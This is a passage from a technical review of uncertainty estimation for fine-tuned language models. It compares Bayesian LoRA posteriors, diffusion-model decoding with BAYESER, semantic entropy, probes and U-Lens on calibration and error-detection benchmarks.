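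Kuśmierczyk and colleagues left out the point estimate because it has no posterior, and so no mutual information. But the entropy of its predictions can serve as a detector, and it sometimes beat a SWAG posterior in the tests of small adapter matrices. Without that baseline, the figures of 0.79 to 0.81 don't show that the posterior helped.

### Choosing which questions to label

In active learning, the model's uncertainty determines which questions a person labels next. Samplawski and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B on the plotted-curve questions. Each round, they added ten labels and trained a new adapter from scratch for 1,000 steps on all the labels so far.

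The researchers used Bayesian active learning by disagreement with the Bayesian methods, picking the questions with the highest mutual information. With the point estimates, they used entropy, which can also be high on ambiguous questions.

All the Bayesian methods except Laplace had a lower NLL than the point estimates. ScalaBL did especially well, and ensembles and Training-Free Bayesianization were also strong. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL's small number of random weights acts as a useful constraint when there is little data. After training on all 10,000 questions, ScalaBL and the ensemble had higher NLLs than ordinary fine-tuning, so a method that works well with few labels may not be the right one when there are more.

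The small number of questions explains the poor curvature estimate that they blame for Laplace's failure. With ten questions and four options each, the curvature matrix has a rank of at most 30, so the disagreement between draws comes almost entirely from the prior and contains little information about what the model learned from the labels.

This is the best evidence in the benchmark for Bayesian adapters, but it doesn't show that they chose better questions, because they tend to have a better NLL than a point estimate when trained on any small set of questions, however it was chosen. Running each method with randomly chosen questions would separate the two effects, as would training one common model on the questions each method selected.

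Temperature scaling doesn't suit this setting well because it needs labelled data. The task's validation set has 1,000 labelled questions, as many as 100 rounds of active learning would collect.

### Decisions about errors

Whether calibration is enough depends on the decision. Suppose a clinic pays $5 for a doctor to review an answer and loses $100 for each mistake that gets through. If the doctor is always right, the clinic should review any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. An overconfident model might give 100 answers a confidence of 0.98 when only 88 of them are right. The clinic would then review none of them and lose $1,200, while reviewing them all would have cost $500. With a temperature that lowers the confidence to 0.88, the clinic would review them all.

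If the doctor instead has time to review exactly ten of every 100 answers, only the ranking of answers by uncertainty matters. On two-choice questions, temperature scaling can't improve that ranking, but a posterior over weights might. We can test this by removing the 10% of answers with the highest uncertainty under each method and comparing the error rates among the rest.

Coscia and colleagues measured something similar with a transformer for materials instead of a language model. They fine-tuned it to predict the band gaps of porous crystals called metal–organic frameworks. A material's band gap affects how well it conducts electricity. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.346 for BaLoRA and 0.309 for an ensemble of LoRA adapters, where 1 would mean that more uncertain predictions always had larger errors. BaLoRA needed only one training run, and its correlation improved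 with more draws.

The difference between 0.346 and 0.309 would hardly change a decision. If uncertainty and error follow a Gaussian relationship, about 62% of the predictions in BaLoRA's more uncertain half would have errors above the median, compared with 60% for the ensemble and 50% for a random ranking. Coscia and colleagues didn't use the uncertainty to choose materials. To test the methods directly, one could give both the same budget of accurate but slow band-gap calculations and count how many useful materials each finds.

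## Free-form answers

When a model picks one of four options, a single probability gives its confidence. A written answer is a sequence of tokens, and the model gives it the probability

p(y | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The probability of a whole answer is a poor measure of confidence because it shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 0.98, an answer of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.36 and one of 200 tokens has 0.02, even if both are right. The model also divides probability among different wordings of the same answer. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) gives the example of a model that might answer "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" or "It is Edinburgh". If each has a probability of 0.4, the model is 80% confident in Edinburgh, but neither sentence's probability shows this.

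Good calibration on single tokens doesn't ensure good calibration on whole answers. On Wikipedia text, Lin and colleagues found that next-token predictions had an expected calibration error of 1.48% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.41% with Bayesian-LoRA. But when Jiang and Park tested a different model on programming problems, its confidence in whole answers was off by about 30 percentage points. Most tokens are easy to predict from the ones before them, and predicting them well has little to do with whether the answer is right.

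### Averaging tokens or sampling whole answers

A system with several draws of the weights can average their probabilities at each token or write one whole answer with each draw. The two methods can give quite different results. Suppose a model answers a question about a drug dose with a number and a unit. Under the first draw, it writes "5" with probability 0.9 and "500" with probability 0.1, then "mg" with probability 0.9 and "µg" with probability 0.1, whichever number it wrote. The second draw swaps the probabilities in each pair. The most likely answer is therefore 5 mg under the first draw and 500 µg, a tenth as much, under the second.

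| Answer | Averaging at each token | One answer per draw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 500 µg | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 500 mg | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 5 µg | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Averaging the predictions from different draws of the weights at each token gives 500 mg a probability of 25%, although each draw gives it only 9% and it is a hundred times the larger of the two favoured doses. Using a single draw for each whole answer keeps the number and the unit consistent and matches the Bayesian average over answers.

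Averaging at each token can also give the whole answer the correct probability, if the system reweights the draws after each token. Once the answer begins with "500", the draw that favours this number should count nine times as much as the other. The unit is then mg with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and 500 mg has the correct probability of 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09.

Equal weights also exaggerate the disagreement between the two draws. Each of the two tokens has a mutual information of 0.368 nats, which gives 0.736 for the answer, above the maximum of 0.693 for two draws. The correct total is lower, at 0.514, because part of the disagreement about the unit repeats the disagreement about the number.

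### Bayesian-LoRA on mathematics

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for one pass over the MATH training problems. The NLL and ECE below are for the written reasoning, and the accuracy is for the final answers.

| Method | NLL | ECE (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.165 | 12.2 | 49.8 |
| Dropout | 2.103 | 11.9 | 50.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.96 | 10.7 | 49.9 |
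| Laplace | 0.81 | 7.12 | 49.8 |
| BLoB, ten draws | 1.21 | 8.41 | 47.2 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four draws | 0.513 | 5.81 | 51.1 |

Bayesian-LoRA did best on all three measures. Its advantage was smaller on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, where NLL fell from 1.096 to 0.721 and ECE from 8.96% to 6.32%, while accuracy barely changed.

The paper reports an ECE of 5.81% but doesn't say what counts as a prediction in a written solution. It gives only the usual formula with 15 bins. If every token counts as a prediction, this ECE doesn't show that solutions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

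The baseline also looks weak. If the NLL is an average over tokens, a value of 2.165 means the fine-tuned model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 0.11. In the same paper, ordinary fine-tuning had an NLL of 1.75 on Wikipedia text, which is usually harder to predict than worked mathematics. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a problem with the baseline.

Lin and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition. Ordinary fine-tuning and Bayesian-LoRA each solved 24. Bayesian-LoRA had a lower NLL (0.114 against 0.298) and ECE (5.3% against 11.3%). If this ECE was computed over whole answers, 30 problems are too few to interpret it.

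### Deciding which tokens to fix first

Jiang and Park use a distribution over weights to control how a diffusion language model generates text. The model starts with a sequence of masked positions and fills in some of them at each step. A filled token stays fixed and becomes context for the rest, so filling a position while its token is still uncertain can spoil the answer. Usually, the model fills every position where the top token's probability exceeds a threshold.

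BAYESER adds untrained LoRA adapters to the model, with B at zero and A at its random starting value A₀, and fits a Laplace approximation there without fine-tuning. The posterior is therefore centred exactly on the released model.

In this posterior, the spread of A comes only from the prior. While B is zero, BA is zero whatever A is, so changing A has no effect on the output. The gradient for A is zero, and so is its part of the Fisher information, which leaves each weight in A with the prior variance 1/λ. The training data can narrow only B. A still affects the predictions, because a draw changes the model's weights by

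(α/r)(dB·A₀ + dB·dA)

where dB and dA are the random offsets. The data-informed part of the posterior thus works through the random directions in A₀. Dubovik and colleagues got much worse results from random directions than from directions taken from the pretrained matrix, so a better choice of A₀ might help here too.

At each step, BAYESER does the following:

1. Run the released model and keep the 256 highest-scoring tokens for each masked position.
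2. Run the model with each of ten draws of the weights, and average the probabilities with equal weights.
3. Count the positions where the top token's averaged probability is at least 0.85 or 0.9, depending on the setting.
4. Fill that many positions, or one if there are none, starting with those where the averaged distribution has the lowest entropy.

Jiang and Park define the confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities its tokens had when the model fixed them. The ECE compares this confidence with whether the answer passes the task's own test. The table shows accuracy and then ECE, both in percent, for Dream-7B, a diffusion model with seven billion weights. The "entropy only" column gives results for choosing positions by the released model's entropy, without a posterior.

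| Task | Usual threshold | Entropy only | BAYESER, best accuracy | BAYESER, best calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 57.6 / 29.2 | 57.0 / 29.0 | 57.5 / 23.5 | 56.7 / 16.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 / 30.9 | 57.3 / 27.3 | 56.3 / 24.8 | 55.1 / 20.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 / 10.0 | 78.2 / 7.1 | 78.0 / 7.2 | 76.9 / 6.5 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 42.4 / 45.5 | 40.0 / 46.3 | 43.5 / 42.7 | 43.5 / 42.7 |
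| Sudoku | 97.6 / 3.1 | 97.6 / 3.0 | 97.5 / 4.0 | 97.4 / 3.0 |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 18.9 / 66.5 | 23.9 / 60.1 | 32.1 / 29.0 | 27.8 / 25.7 |

The posterior clearly lowered the ECE on programming and number puzzles. The HumanEval result is encouraging because it reused the posterior fitted on MBPP. On GSM8K, entropy alone gave most of the benefit.

However, a lower ECE did not make the confidence scores very informative. On MBPP, the best-calibrated setting had a Brier score of 0.256, while a constant confidence equal to that setting's accuracy would score 0.245. A constant would also beat BAYESER on HumanEval, MATH500 and Countdown. The geometric mean may be part of the reason. If a program has 199 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one crucial token with a probability of 0.5, the mean is still 0.987, so the uncertain token barely lowers it. Jiang and Park don't test temperature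 scaling, which might lower the ECE without any draws.

Results were weaker on LLaDA-8B, another diffusion model. The ECE rose slightly on three of the six tasks, and accuracy fell from 35.1% to 28.8% on Countdown.

The results again depended strongly on the prior precision λ. With random weights in the last four layers, Dream-7B solved 58.6% of 128 MBPP problems at λ = 500, 46.1% at λ = 200 and none at λ = 100. Ranking positions by mutual information instead of total entropy usually did worse on these problems. With random weights in one layer and λ = 200, the model solved 48.4% using mutual information and 57.0% using total entropy.

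BAYESER's running time increases with the number of random layers. On HumanEval, the usual threshold took 13.4 minutes, while BAYESER took 17 to 22 minutes with one random layer and 29 to 53 with four. BAYESER also needed about 8% to 9% more memory.

### Choosing between finished answers

For models that write from left to right, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, use draws of the weights to choose between whole answers. Minimum Bayes risk decoding generates several candidates and picks the one with the lowest expected loss against other answers that the model might give. With S draws of the weights, the choice is

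ŷ = argmin_y (1/S) Σₛ E[ℓ(y, y′)], with y′ drawn from pₛ

where ℓ measures how much two answers differ. An answer does well if it is close to what many plausible models would write.

Daheim and colleagues report that this improves the choice of answers and decisions about when not to answer, with larger gains when the draws make more diverse predictions. It doesn't have to take extra computation, because a system that already samples ten answers can generate each one with a different draw of the weights.

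### Methods that use one set of weights

Semantic entropy handles different wordings by grouping answers by meaning. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting made-up content, implements it in these steps:

1. Sample several answers from the model.
2. Put two answers in the same group if a separate language model judges that each implies the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals to sum to one.
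4. Take the entropy of the group totals, H = −Σ p_c log p_c.

Suppose ten equally probable answers all have different wordings, but six mean Edinburgh, three mean Glasgow and one means Aberdeen. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 2.30 nats, while grouping them by meaning gives 0.90. The method needs no training, but it requires ten sampled answers and up to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another.

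Stated confidence takes less computation. The model can give a percentage along with its answer, which adds a few tokens, or it can judge in a second call whether its answer is true. The second method, called P(True), uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Space* that the confidence models put into words is often too high.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. It needs no further answers at test time, but training it requires labeled answers. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) trained probes for three models with seven or eight billion weights. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, a probe that used the meanings of 20 sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised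 it to 0.884, and adding activations raised it to 0.908. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the same additions raised the AUROC from 0.922 to 0.965.

These results don't show how well activations would work alone, because every probe also used the 20 answers. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.796 to 0.807. Each answer there is a single letter, so two answers can't express the same meaning in different words. Multiple-choice tests therefore can't show which of these methods works best on free text.

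Braun and colleagues compared several of these methods with *TokUR* (2025), which adds low-rank noise to the weights and measures the uncertainty of each token. They tested three reasoning models, each with roughly 24 to 31 billion weights, on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The AUROC, given in percent, measures how well each method ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so the last column compares only answers of similar length.

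| Method | Needed besides the answer | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | Nothing | 68.6 | 52.4 |
| Average token entropy | Nothing | 67.3 | 65.9 |
| P(True) | One more call | 56.7 | 55.6 |
| Noise in the weights (TokUR) | Five more passes | 69.6 | 60.2 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers | 67.8 | 66.0 |
| Supervised internal direction | Labelled examples | 68.8 | 63.3 |
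| U-Lens | A one-time analysis of the model | 71.1 | 69.2 |

Braun and colleagues propose U-Lens, which measures how closely the activations at the end of the reasoning match directions linked to words of doubt, and multiplies the result by the average token entropy.

Adding noise to the weights did better than semantic entropy across all answers but worse among answers of similar length, and it was only one point better than counting tokens. The first AUROC column matters more to someone who just wants to catch errors, because they can use length as a signal. Semantic entropy was hardly better than average token entropy, which requires no generation beyond the original answer.

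### Sampling answers or sampling weights

Defenders of Bayesian methods object that answers sampled from one set of weights can't show uncertainty about the weights. Liang and colleagues explain that separating this uncertainty from ambiguity in the question requires a distribution over weights. A model that has learned a wrong dose with near certainty will give that dose in all ten sampled answers, so the semantic entropy will be zero. If asked to name any Scottish city, it may give ten different correct answers, and the semantic entropy will be high. Sampling several sets of weights could in principle distinguish these cases, because the dose might vary from one set to another while every set might spread its probability over the same cities.

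People mostly want to know which answers are wrong, whatever the cause. Herbold and Lemmerich drop the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty because it isn't always clear and is irrelevant to many applications. A single set of weights can also reflect gaps in the training data. If documents disagree about a fact, training rewards the model for spreading its probability over several answers, and sampling can reveal that spread.

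The reply is especially strong for facts learned in pretraining, because an adapter posterior leaves the pretrained weights fixed. BAYESER has the same limitation even though it starts from the released model, because it computes curvature only from task examples. The Bayesian argument is stronger for behaviour learned from a small fine-tuning set.

No study seems to compare the two approaches on the same generated answers with equal computation. Braun and colleagues come close, but five passes over a finished answer take much less computation than writing ten new ones, and they did not test a Laplace or variational posterior. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) includes semantic entropy, an ensemble of five adapters and Laplace posteriors with 20 draws, but it scores the ensemble only on the first token, where two adapters can differ just because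 one begins with "The" and the other with "It".

A fair test could take one answer to each question and compare how well two methods predict whether it is right. The first would sample ten more answers from the trained adapter, and the second would generate one answer from each of ten draws from the posterior over the adapter's weights. Both would group the answers by meaning and use the same entropy formula. The second method would still take somewhat more computation, because the posterior draws can't share an attention cache for the question. The test should also include several sampling temperatures for the single adapter, since noise in the weights may help only by making the answers more varied.
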